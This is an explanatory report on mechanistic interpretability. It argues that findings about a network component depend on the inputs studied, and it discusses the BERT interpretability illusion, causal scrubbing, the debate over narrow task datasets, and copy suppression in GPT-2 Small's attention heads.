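# On which inputs does a neural network mechanism act? Estimating and fully characterising a component's behaviour

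## Components, mechanisms and the inputs they act on

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside trained neural networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody specifies what the resulting parts do, so researchers try to work that out afterwards. A typical finding assigns a role to one internal part, such as copying names or responding to French text. The evidence usually comes from running the network on some collection of inputs, recording the part's output and sometimes altering it.

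Researchers can run only a tiny fraction of the inputs that a network accepts, but the aims of mechanistic interpretability extend well beyond those inputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list safety guarantees that hold beyond the evaluated inputs among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most necessary. Whether a finding about one part of a network helps with these aims depends on how well researchers can estimate or describe what that part does on inputs they have not run.

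### Neurons, attention heads and learned features

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. It keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position. Each layer computes updates from these vectors and adds the updates to them. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. A component is a named internal part of the network whose output a researcher can record or alter.

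A neuron is the smallest component in common use. It multiplies the vector at one position by a fixed set of weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a non-linear function, for example one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The network then scales a fixed output vector by that activation and adds it to the residual stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the input weights as a pattern detector, with the activation setting how much of the output vector is added.

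An attention head moves information between positions. Its output at position i is

output(i) = Σ α(i, j) · x(j) · W, summed over all positions j up to and including i,

where x(j) is the vector at position j, α(i, j) is an attention weight and W is a fixed matrix. One half of the head, the query-key part, compares position i with each available position and converts the scores into the attention weights, so it determines which positions the head attends to. The matrix W belongs to the other half, the output-value part, which determines what the head copies from those positions. A well-known case is the induction head. In a text that runs A B … A, it attends to the token B that followed the first A and makes B more probable as the next token. Since the attention weights always sum to one, a head attends to something on every input. Calling a head "active" therefore requires a criterion, such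 as an output vector longer than a stated threshold.

Many neurons are polysemantic: they have several unrelated behaviours on different inputs. A common explanation is that networks encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons, though Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. To find a cleaner unit, researchers learn features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, on the vectors from one place in the model. Its encoder turns each vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions, with those numbers as the weights. Training penalises reconstruction error and large numbers in the list. Each direction is a feature, and its number in the list is the feature's activation.

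The choice of inputs matters even before anyone interprets learned features, because an autoencoder trained on activations from a different body of text can learn different features. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat-formatted text had them.

### Ablation, circuits and mechanisms

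Recording a component's activity shows when it is active, but not whether the rest of the network uses its output. To test that, researchers ablate the component by replacing its output with zero, its mean output or its output on another input. They then run the rest of the network and measure how much the final output changes.

The choice of substitute can affect the result. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the network away from the activations it normally produces, so a large change may reflect general damage and reveal little about the component's role. Using a mean avoids some of this but requires a set of inputs to average over, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes that dataset in its definition of mean ablation. The measured effect on even a single input can therefore depend on the other inputs used to compute the substitute.

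A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. A standard test case is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which a capable model completes with "John". *MechRL* (2026) describes how to check a proposed circuit for this behaviour. The researcher runs the network on the sentence, replaces the value of every connection outside the circuit with its value from a run on the same sentence with one name changed, and compares the next-token predictions with the intact network's. The circuit is faithful if the predictions barely differ.

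Datasets also define the behaviour being studied. Barez and colleagues explain that this line of work defines a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it, and counts a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalises the same dependence by always describing a circuit as a circuit of a network "on S", where S is a set of inputs. A mechanism is the computation that one or more components carry out, described as a rule from their inputs to their outputs. A circuit diagram alone lists the parts and connections but does not give this rule.

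### Domain, activation distribution and effect

Let a(x) be a component's output on an input x. For a language model, x is a stretch of text up to a given position. The input distribution, written D, is the set of probabilities with which inputs occur in the setting that a claim is about. Let e(x) be the size of the component's effect on x: the change in the network's output, or in its loss, when a researcher ablates the component on that input. (The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next.)

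Three separate questions then arise about the component:

- On which inputs does it act? The answer is the domain of its mechanism, the set of inputs for which e(x) exceeds a stated threshold.
- How often and how strongly is it active? The answer is its activation distribution, the distribution of a(x) when x comes from D. For features, a common summary is the feature density, the share of tokens on which the activation is not zero.
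- What does it change? The answer is its effect, which includes the direction of the change (the tokens that become more or less probable) as well as the size e(x).

A component may be active on an input where removing it changes nothing. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat explanations of what activates a component separately from explanations of its downstream effects, though they prefer descriptions that cover both.

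Once the weights and the method of ablation are fixed, a(x) and e(x) are fixed functions. Changing the input distribution does not alter these functions or the set of inputs in the domain. It changes only how much each input counts in a summary. Two laboratories that run the same neuron on different text can therefore report different activation frequencies and both be correct.

Two further quantities measure how well a verbal description such as "copies names" fits a component. Specificity is the share of activating inputs that fit the description. Sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the component. Both depend on D because they are proportions of inputs.

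### Averages, worst cases and full characterisation

Claims about a component also differ in logical strength. Let q(x) be the quantity a claim is about, either the component's output or the size of its effect.

An average claim gives the expected value of q(x) when x is drawn from D. A worst-case claim gives the largest value of q(x) over a set of inputs S, or an upper bound on it. A full characterisation gives a rule r(x) that either equals q(x) for every x in S or is proven to differ from it by at most a stated error δ for every x in S. With this rule, one can in principle compute the largest value of q(x) over S and its average under any distribution on S, each to within δ.

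An upper limit on the worst-case effect also limits the average, but the average only weakly constrains the worst case. Inputs with total probability p and an effect of size M add only p × M to the average, which is negligible when p is small enough, even if M is large. If the average effect is μ, then effects of size t or more occur with probability at most μ/t. This limits how often large effects occur, but not how large a rare one can be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies this point to safety work, where a circuit that accounts for average behaviour may leave out a pathway that activates only under adversarial or unusual prompts.

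The choice between averages and worst cases also arises for ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into small subcomponents and labels some of them unnecessary on a given input. If the labels are right, removing those subcomponents in any combination and to any degree should not spoil the output. Testing every combination would take too many runs, so the method samples some at random to estimate the average error and searches for others that make the error as large as possible. If the search finds no bad case, one may still exist among the ablations it did not test.

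A claim about an average includes the rule used for sampling. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) tests simplified explanations of a network by swapping individual activation values with values from other inputs. A swap probability of 0.1 tests whether the explanation holds under mild disturbance, and 0.5 tests it under much more severe disturbance. A score at 0.1 is no evidence of the same score at 0.5. Likewise, a score on inputs selected by one rule is no evidence of the same score on inputs selected by another.

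### Which set of inputs

"The inputs" can mean at least three things. A task dataset is a collection built to test one behaviour, for example a thousand variations on the sentence about John and Mary. Its examples are similar, which makes ablation results easy to interpret. The training data is the text the network learned from. It is far larger and more varied, so researchers use samples of it, or public text when the developer has not released the original. Deployment inputs are what people and programs send to the finished model. Nobody has them in advance, and their mix changes as the model's uses change.

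The set of all possible inputs contains every token sequence the network accepts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. An average over this set has no natural meaning, because it depends on the probability assigned to each sequence, and equal probabilities would produce an average almost entirely over gibberish. Worst-case claims and full characterisations don't require probabilities, so they make sense for all possible inputs, but they are also the hardest claims to establish there.

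### An invented example

A hypothetical attention head has three behaviours. Real attention heads can be polysemantic too. The head is active on 0.5% of tokens in the training distribution, D. On 70% of these it shows behaviour A, copying a person's name from earlier in the text. On 29% it shows behaviour B, attending to an unclosed bracket and making a closing bracket more probable. On the remaining 1% it shows behaviour C, copying a long number, such as an account number, from earlier in the text. Ablating the head raises the loss by a fixed amount for each behaviour and has no effect on other tokens.

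| Behaviour | Share of active tokens | Tokens per million | Rise in loss per token | Total rise per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copies a name | 70% | 3,500 | 0.5 | 1,750 |
| B: closes a bracket | 29% | 1,450 | 0.1 | 145 |
| C: copies a long number | 1% | 50 | 4.0 | 200 |
| All active tokens | 100% | 5,000 | 0.42 (mean) | 2,095 |

A researcher who wants to know how the model handles names writes 1,000 sentences, each ending just before a name from earlier in the sentence should be repeated, and examines the head at the final position. In every sentence, the head is active and attends to the right name, and ablating it raises the loss by 0.5. The researcher concludes that this is a name-copying head. The evidence looks strong because the activations, attention weights and ablations all agree, and another 1,000 sentences of the same kind would give the same result. The conclusion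 is correct for sentences of this kind.

Problems arise when researchers drop the qualification "for sentences of that kind". The description "copies names" necessarily has a specificity of 100% on the task dataset, because every input the researcher included fits the description. Under D, its specificity is 70%. The dataset can still give a fair estimate of sensitivity if its sentences resemble the places where names recur in ordinary text, but it contains no evidence that the head is inactive on 99.5% of tokens.

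The researcher is also wrong about the head's effect. They would expect removing the head to impair only name copying, but about 16% of the total rise in loss comes from B and C. The largest effect is 0.5 in the task dataset and 4 under D. Behaviour C produces the effect of 4 but occurs on one token in 20,000, so finding it by chance takes a large sample. The domain depends on the threshold for e(x). At a threshold of 0.2, it includes the A and C tokens but no B tokens, even though B accounts for more than a quarter of the head's activity.

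Suppose a company deploys the model in a code editor, where the contexts for B are ten times as common and those for A and C are as common as before. The head is now active on about 1.8% of tokens, and only 19% of its activity is name copying. "Bracket-closing head" would be the better short label, although the weights haven't changed.

Even the complete table does not fully characterise the head over all possible inputs. It classifies the head's activity only on text that occurs in the training data, and the head could have a fourth behaviour on sequences that never occur there. A full characterisation would also have to give the head's output on those sequences, either exactly or within a proved error bound.

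## Why a finding on one set of inputs may fail on another

The researcher in the invented example drew a sound conclusion about 1,000 sentences and an unsound one about an attention head. The same mistake is possible with any component. The general argument runs as follows:

1. A component computes one fixed function, and the network uses that function on every input.
2. A dataset shows the function's values on only some of those inputs.
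3. Different functions can have the same values on those inputs and different values elsewhere.
4. A claim about what the component does is therefore incomplete until the researcher states which inputs, or which input distribution, it covers.

### How well the argument holds

A component computes the same function on every input, because a trained network applies the same weights to a legal contract as to a poem. Some models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, but a skipped component can count as outputting zero. Further training changes the weights, so a finding is established only for the version of the network studied.

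A label such as "responds to French text" describes the function from the text to a neuron's activation. The neuron's own rule is short, and anyone with the weights knows it exactly, but the full function is more complicated because it includes all the processing in earlier layers.

A finding on one dataset may fail on other inputs more because of how the dataset's inputs were chosen than because they are a small share of all possible inputs. A random sample from D also covers a tiny fraction of possible inputs, yet it supports estimates of averages under D, much as a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people supports an estimate about millions. Interpretability researchers often write a task dataset by hand or look only at the inputs with the highest activations, and neither procedure gives a random sample.

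Different functions can trivially agree on a dataset, because any function can be changed outside the dataset without changing its values on it. This matters only if training produces such functions. Attention heads make them easy to produce, because the attention weights at each position must sum to one.

Take a hypothetical head that suggests nouns related to an earlier noun. It gives that noun a raw score of 4, the first token of the text a score of 0 and any Python keyword a score of 10, and it adds something to the residual stream only when it attends to the noun. To convert scores into attention weights, the head raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. In a news article with no Python keywords, the weight on the noun is

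e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) ≈ 0.98.

In a Python file that contains one keyword, it is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰ + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.002.

The head works on news articles but is almost inactive on code. On news articles, its output is identical to that of a simpler head with no special score for keywords, so testing on more news articles could not distinguish the two. Reading the noun's score of 4 from the weights would not help either, because the score's effect depends on which other tokens are present.

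One can fairly object that researchers never treat all functions as equally likely. They prefer the simplest rule that fits, as scientists in every field do when they extrapolate. The argument so far therefore shows only that a finding can fail on other inputs, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

A claim that some input makes the head copy a name doesn't need to state a set of inputs, because one example proves it. Other claims are incomplete if they don't state which inputs they cover, though they may still be true of all inputs. Even a rule that is right on every input may not identify the mechanism that produces the behaviour, a separate problem that a later section covers.

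### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that findings of this sort can fail in a real network. BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, adds a special token at the start of each sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues represented the whole sentence by the final-layer vector at that token, a list of 768 numbers. They call each coordinate of the vector a neuron, a looser use of the word than the definition given earlier.

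The experiment used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random subset of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, the researchers listed the ten sentences in each corpus that activated it most and looked for something they had in common. This is still a common way to guess what a component represents.

Neuron 221 is their main example. On the Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs by artists such as Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's stadium talks in 2006 or an air battle in 1940. On the novels, they described characters pulling objects out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Someone with only one of these corpora would have had a clear and apparently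 well-supported label for the neuron.

The researchers had two annotators look at each set of ten sentences to find out how common this was. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random. The researchers also included random directions, which are mixtures of all 768 coordinates with randomly chosen weights.

| Ten sentences shown | Number annotated | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Neither saw a pattern |
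|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest scores on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

These samples are small, but the gap between 80% and 14% is too wide to put down to chance. If we treat each set as an independent draw, the 95% intervals are about 61% to 91% and about 5% to 31%. The gap is narrower if we count every set in which at least one annotator saw a pattern, which includes 88% of the neurons' sets and 52% of the random sets. This suggests that people find patterns in unselected sentences fairly easily. But the patterns in the neurons' sets were stronger, covering 6.8 of the ten sentences on average, against 5.1 in the random sets where annotators found one.

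The patterns depended on the corpus. Even after grouping equivalent annotations, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

The random directions did just as well as the neurons. The top ten sentences for a random direction nearly always share a theme, though there is no reason to expect a random mixture of coordinates to represent song titles or military history. A clear theme among a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme, even within a single corpus.

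### Where the patterns came from

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of the space. The highest-scoring sentences along any direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus.

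The activation values also differed: when the researchers compared pairs of corpora for the same neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than every top-ten sentence from the other. If a researcher had merged two such corpora and listed a single top ten, all ten sentences would have come from one corpus, and the researcher would have missed the second pattern. The paper's advice to use several datasets therefore works best when researchers inspect each dataset separately.

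Another proposed cause is that BERT places sentences with similar content close together. The sentences furthest along a direction are then often neighbours, and they share a topic whether or not the direction is related to that topic. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two sets of distances overlapped more when annotators had seen a pattern (a score of 0.026) than when they had not (0.010). The difference was statistically significant across all corpora combined (p = 0.0004), but not at the usual 0.05 level in either of the two Wikipedia corpora alone.

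A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. These outliers do not explain the whole effect, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

The remaining cause is annotator error. The six annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 patterns per direction to 1.6.

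The paper also separates three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common wherever one starts in the space.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no associated direction at all.

Only a global concept would justify applying a neuron's label to new kinds of text. To look for such concepts, the researchers took 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus into five groups by activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron–token pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four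 corpora.

About one trend in fourteen held up in all four corpora, which is far more than chance predicts. If the corpora were independent, fewer than one pair in ten million would show a trend in all four. BERT seems to have some global directions, and the tokens with the most of these shared trends include quotation marks, pronouns and common verbs. The top ten sentences are a poor way to find such directions, because each sentence touches on several concepts and the ten may share concepts other than the one the direction represents.

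The study covers one older model and one kind of vector, and it examines earlier layers only informally, so its percentages are weak evidence about components in current models. Later work has replaced the coordinates with learned features, and the top-ten lists with descriptions scored over a component's full range of activation. The study still shows that a pattern can be consistent and visible to independent annotators in one corpus but absent from another.

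### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A label can fail on a second corpus because it describes the component's behaviour too narrowly, even if the component does only one thing. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of a neuron that someone labels a golden retriever detector, but that turns out to detect U-shaped floppy ears, which several breeds have.

A polysemantic neuron that responded to both golden retrievers and tax forms would need a separate description for each, whereas a single broader description fixes the label in the floppy-ear case. The examples in the original dataset might look the same in both cases, with a golden retriever in every picture. Neuron 221 could in principle be of either kind, since nobody has ruled out that song questions, dated events and characters emptying their pockets share a property.

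### Causal scrubbing

Top-activating examples are weak evidence, and even a more rigorous test may not remove the problem. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose such a test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. An explanation of a network implies which internal values could be swapped without changing the network's behaviour, so a researcher can swap them and check whether the behaviour changes.

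An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines the behaviour under explanation as an expected value,

E[f(x)], with x drawn from D,

where f combines the network with whatever the researcher measures, such as its loss. The test then has three stages:

1. The researcher states which components matter for the behaviour and which property of the input each one's output depends on.
2. For each test input, the researcher replaces the outputs that supposedly don't matter with outputs from other inputs chosen at random. If an output supposedly depends only on one property, such as which name occurs twice, its replacement comes from a random input that has the same property.
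3. The researcher recalculates the average of f. If the explanation is right, the average should stay about the same.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies this to a small language model's induction behaviour and to a model that checks whether brackets balance.

The test uses the distribution both for the inputs on which the researcher measures f and for the replacement values. If every sentence in the dataset is in English and ends just before a name, every replacement also comes from such a sentence. The swaps never change anything that all the inputs share, so the test can't show whether a component depends on it. A pass or a fail therefore applies only to an explanation of a particular network on a particular distribution, and the researcher would need to repeat the test for a new distribution.

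For the invented attention head, the explanation "this head copies names and does nothing else" passes on the researcher's 1,000 sentences but is wrong on ordinary text. It implies that the head's output is irrelevant near brackets and account numbers, so the test replaces the output there. If this raises the loss as much as ablation did, the total rise is 345 per million tokens. The average rise of 0.000345 per token would be easy to miss, but anyone who looked at the tokens one by one would notice the rise of 4.0 on some of them. Averages can also hide errors that cancel, when the replacements raise the loss on some inputs and lower it on others.

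An explanation can fail a test even on a narrow distribution of inputs. Alexandre Variengien, who helped to find the circuit for the John and Mary sentences in the language model GPT-2 small, later tested that circuit with causal scrubbing. He measured the logit difference, which is how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. With only the circuit's direct interactions preserved, the model kept 22% of its original logit difference, with a spread of 64 percentage points either way. Variengien calls the measurements extremely noisy. His best guess is that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter.

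### The dispute over narrow distributions

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from all this. In a LessWrong forum discussion, Olah objected to explanations that hold only on narrow distributions and mentioned causal scrubbing work as a particular concern. He recalled investigating how language models do arithmetic in Anthropic's early days, when he gave the model only arithmetic expressions. He immediately saw interesting patterns and began to form partial explanations. When he returned to the full training distribution, these explanations no longer held. The components he had connected with arithmetic also did other things, which were often their main activity.

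This is an anecdote with no published numbers, and Olah calls the investigation casual and far less rigorous than causal scrubbing. He expected his account to be incomplete even for arithmetic, but says he is "100x more worried" that it misrepresented the general situation. More work on arithmetic could have made the account of arithmetic more complete, but it would never have revealed what those components did in ordinary text.

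Olah wants to know whether a model will behave safely on inputs unlike those researchers have studied, where an explanation tied to one distribution is least informative. He draws a comparison with proteins that compete to bind to a target. A biologist who knows how strongly each protein binds and which proteins are present can work out which ones block which others, and can do so again for a new mixture, whereas a list of observed blockings covers only mixtures that have occurred.

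He still wants to use the data distribution, because examples of a network running help researchers understand it, as they would with an unfamiliar program. Some judgements also require a distribution. A small transformer's weights may contain many associations between tokens, some useful and some accidental, and researchers cannot tell which are bugs without considering the text or task the model is for.

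A commenter who replied to him was sympathetic but asked whether his own side's best-known result had the same limitation. The commenter pointed out that induction heads also do some unspecified amount of work unrelated to induction, so calling them induction heads also describes only part of what they do on a particular distribution. The commenter granted, though, that induction comes up in far more text than the John and Mary task does.

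Olah moderately disagreed. He thinks that most induction heads mainly do induction, perhaps with some other behaviour mixed in, and that this is enough for many purposes. If a component's other behaviours are weak, they will disturb an analysis only slightly. He based his view on an informal look at many random examples, which he said was not very rigorous. The disagreement is partly about how much of a head's activity in broad text fits its label, which more recent studies have begun to measure.

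Another participant, who worked at Redwood Research, asked whether studying a real model on a narrow distribution was any better than training a small model on that distribution alone. They had skimmed between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of web text and thought the exact John and Mary task was far from central to what the model has to do. Olah said he might even prefer the small model. Its narrow distribution is its whole training distribution, so it has no hidden behaviours learned from other text, but nobody knows how closely its mechanisms resemble those of a large model.

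### What a narrow study can establish

Defenders of narrow studies can accept the argument about datasets and still deny that it counts against their work. The claim about the invented head is true as long as it is limited to "sentences of this form", and the head's behaviour on code cannot refute it.

A claim limited to one set of inputs can still be useful. Some questions are about one setting, such as why a model keeps choosing the wrong name in a certain kind of sentence. Some systems receive only one kind of input because their operator controls what goes in. A narrow dataset also keeps most of a component's other behaviours out of the experiment, which makes it easier to see how the parts work together. The result gives researchers a specific hypothesis to test on a wider range of text.

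Arthur Conmy, who also worked on the John and Mary circuit, goes further and says that the explanation "generalises fairly well", citing adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make the model fail. He has a good point, because an explanation of how parts interact can yield predictions about sentences outside the original dataset, which a list of observed outputs cannot. Each correct prediction is a reason to trust the explanation a little further, mainly on sentences that use the same parts in a similar way. The adversarial examples are evidence about how the model picks a name, but they don't show what the same heads do in a recipe or a computer program. Variengien's result also suggests that the explanation leaves out many paths even on the original task.

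How much a narrow study supports therefore depends on the wording of the claim:

| Claim | Can a task dataset support it? |
|---|---|
| The head can copy names. | Yes. One clear case is enough. |
| On sentences of this form, the head copies names. | Yes. |
| This circuit accounts for the model's performance on this dataset. | Yes, if the circuit passes a test on the dataset. |
| The model copies names this way in ordinary text. | Only if the sentences resemble the places where names recur in ordinary text. |
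| The head mainly copies names. | No. This requires a sample of everything the head does under D. |
| Removing the head would harm only name copying. | No. This requires ablations on other text. |
| The head never copies account numbers. | No. This requires a check or a proof over a stated set of inputs. |

A task dataset cannot support most of the claims that developers would want to act on. A developer who deletes a component to remove an unwanted ability needs to know what else will stop working. A developer who uses a feature to detect dangerous requests needs to know how often it will activate on harmless ones, and how often it will fail to activate on dangerous requests in a language or format that the test set lacked. Both need evidence from the inputs the model will receive in use, and a study confined to one task has sampled almost none of them.

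## What attention heads do across the whole training distribution

Several groups of researchers have studied attention heads on text that resembles a model's training data. When they study a head already known from one task, they usually find that it does more than the task showed. Some heads have several unrelated behaviours, only one of which appeared in the task. Others have one broad behaviour, and the task was a special case of it.

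### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 10.7 is the eighth head in the eleventh layer. Researchers who studied the John and Mary sentences called it a negative head because it made the right name less probable. It is not obvious why training would produce a head that favours wrong answers.

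McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the head on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web text on which OpenAI trained the model. They describe its main behaviour as a rule with three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends back to the earlier appearance of that token.
3. The head's output makes that token less probable.

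For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and suppresses the prediction of it, which leaves more probability for "war". Repeating a recent word is often a bad guess in ordinary text, so on average the head lowers the model's loss.

In the John and Mary sentences, though, the right answer is always a name from earlier in the sentence. Other heads copy that name, and head 10.7 then suppresses it, but too weakly to change the model's choice. A researcher who looked only at these sentences would see a head that always works against the right answer. Researchers studying repeated sequences of random tokens had used another label, "anti-induction" heads, for heads that suppress the token that induction would predict. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both tasks and found that the heads that suppressed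 the right name also tended to suppress the repeated token. The two labels seem to describe the same behaviour, and each task shows only part of it.

To test the rule on ordinary text, the researchers looked at the 5% of tokens where ablating the head raised the loss most. These tokens accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. In a sample of them, 80% were cases of copy suppression. The researchers counted a case as copy suppression if one earlier token was among the model's ten most probable predictions at that layer, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten the head suppressed most. The 80% measures specificity only on the inputs where the head helps most.

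An analysis of the head's weights is consistent with the sample. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would do if it attended to only one token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token would be among the ten that the head suppresses most. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases. Many of the exceptions in the vocabulary are function words such as "of" and "the".

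### What the figure of 76.9% measures

The paper's main claim is that copy suppression explains at least 76.9% of the head's role on OpenWebText. To get this figure, the researchers deleted everything from the head's output that the rule does not allow:

1. At each position, they worked out which earlier tokens the model was already predicting, by applying its final output matrix to the residual stream just before the head. They kept what the head copied from the 5% of earlier tokens with the highest predicted probability, and replaced the rest with its mean.
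2. From what was left, they kept only the part that directly lowers the probability of the token that the head was attending to.

They then measured how far the model's predictions had moved from those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Let D(rule) be the average divergence after these deletions, and D(removed) the average after replacing the head's whole direct effect on the output with its mean. The share explained is

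1 − D(rule) / D(removed) = 76.9%.

So the deletions did 23.1% as much damage to the predictions as removing the head. This is a share of an average effect, in which tokens count for more when the head changes the prediction more. It does not mean that the head follows the rule on 76.9% of tokens. Other ways of measuring gave quite different results:

| What the researchers kept or measured | Share explained |
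|---|---|
| Both restrictions, average KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Only the restriction on which tokens the head copies from | 95.2% |
| Only the restriction on what the head does to them | 81.1% |
| Both, on the 1% of tokens where removing the head matters most | 88.1% |
| Both, net change in loss | 82% |
| Both, absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recalculated from the predicted tokens alone | 25% |
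| The same, with related words and fitted corrections for each token | 61% |

The 82% and 45% figures differ because increases and decreases in loss cancel in the net figure but not in the absolute one. Head 10.7 worsens predictions on almost as many tokens as it improves them, so a lot cancels. McDougall and colleagues think the rule does poorly on the many tokens where the head is little use to the model.

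The last two rows show a different kind of gap, which concerns how strongly the head attends to each token. The deletions behind the 76.9% keep the head's own attention weights, so the rule only has to specify which tokens the head may suppress. When the researchers made the rule supply the attention weights too, the share fell to 25%. It recovered to 61% only after they let related words count and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. They acknowledge that they do not explain exactly when or how much the head suppresses. In this report's terms, the paper gives a good average account of the head but is some way from a full characterisation.

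Much of the remainder may be a looser form of copy suppression. For example, if "prisons" appears in the text, the head may suppress "prison" most. In 42% of the cases the researchers examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as its plural or capitalised form. The ablation removes this suppression, which would help to explain why restricting what the head does loses more of its effect than restricting where it attends. In 39 of the 57 worst failures of the 61% version, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that the rule also failed to capture the suppression of names.

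The same deletions also explained over 50% for many other heads in the last three layers, most of which are not thought to suppress copying. Head 10.7 scored highest, so the measure does distinguish it from the others, but their scores make its 76.9% less impressive.

### Head 1.4 of a four-layer model

Copy suppression replaced two narrow labels with one broader label. By contrast, head 1.4 in a small transformer with four attention layers and no neurons showed two different behaviours. Researchers came across it while studying how the model completes the documentation of Python functions. In one part of the prompt it worked as an induction head, and in another it attended to the tokens just before the current one.

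They then took 5,000 random prompts from the model's training data, a mixture of web text and code, and recorded where the head attended from every position, which gave about five million rows of attention weights. They defined a few simple patterns and assigned a row to a pattern if the pattern accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. The head most often attended to a few preceding tokens. The next most common rows were those in which it attended only to the markers at the start or end of a text, which they counted as inactive, and those that fitted no definition.

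Patterns written in advance can only count behaviours that their writer has already thought of, so the unclassified rows matter because they can reveal others. At line breaks followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows fitted none of the definitions. Many of these rows seemed to show the same behaviour, with the head attending from one indented line to an earlier line with a larger indent.

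To test whether the behaviours mattered, the researchers wrote prompts for three of them. At the position where each behaviour should occur, they made the head attend only to the start-of-text marker.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first, intact | After ablation | Mean probability of the right token, intact | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
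| Attending to a larger indent | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to preceding tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

In the induction prompts, ablating the head at any other position lowered the right token's probability by less than five percentage points. Ablating the head at individual positions avoids a problem that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes. If a head has several functions, removing it everywhere disrupts all of them, so the damage shows that the head is important but not what it does.

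The table for the invented head gave the frequency and effect of each behaviour on the same text. For head 1.4, the researchers measured frequencies on ordinary text but effects on prompts they designed. These measurements show that each behaviour can matter a great deal, but not which one contributes most to the model's performance.

### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

Neither head need be typical. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore looked at all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of each layer's twelve heads, joined end to end. Each learned feature is then a direction made of twelve slices, one for each head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. For feature i and head k, the score is

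h(i, k) = length of slice k / total length of all twelve slices.

For each head, the paper looks for a common theme in the text that activated the ten highest-scoring features. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. The paper concludes that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things, though its abstract says at least 90%.

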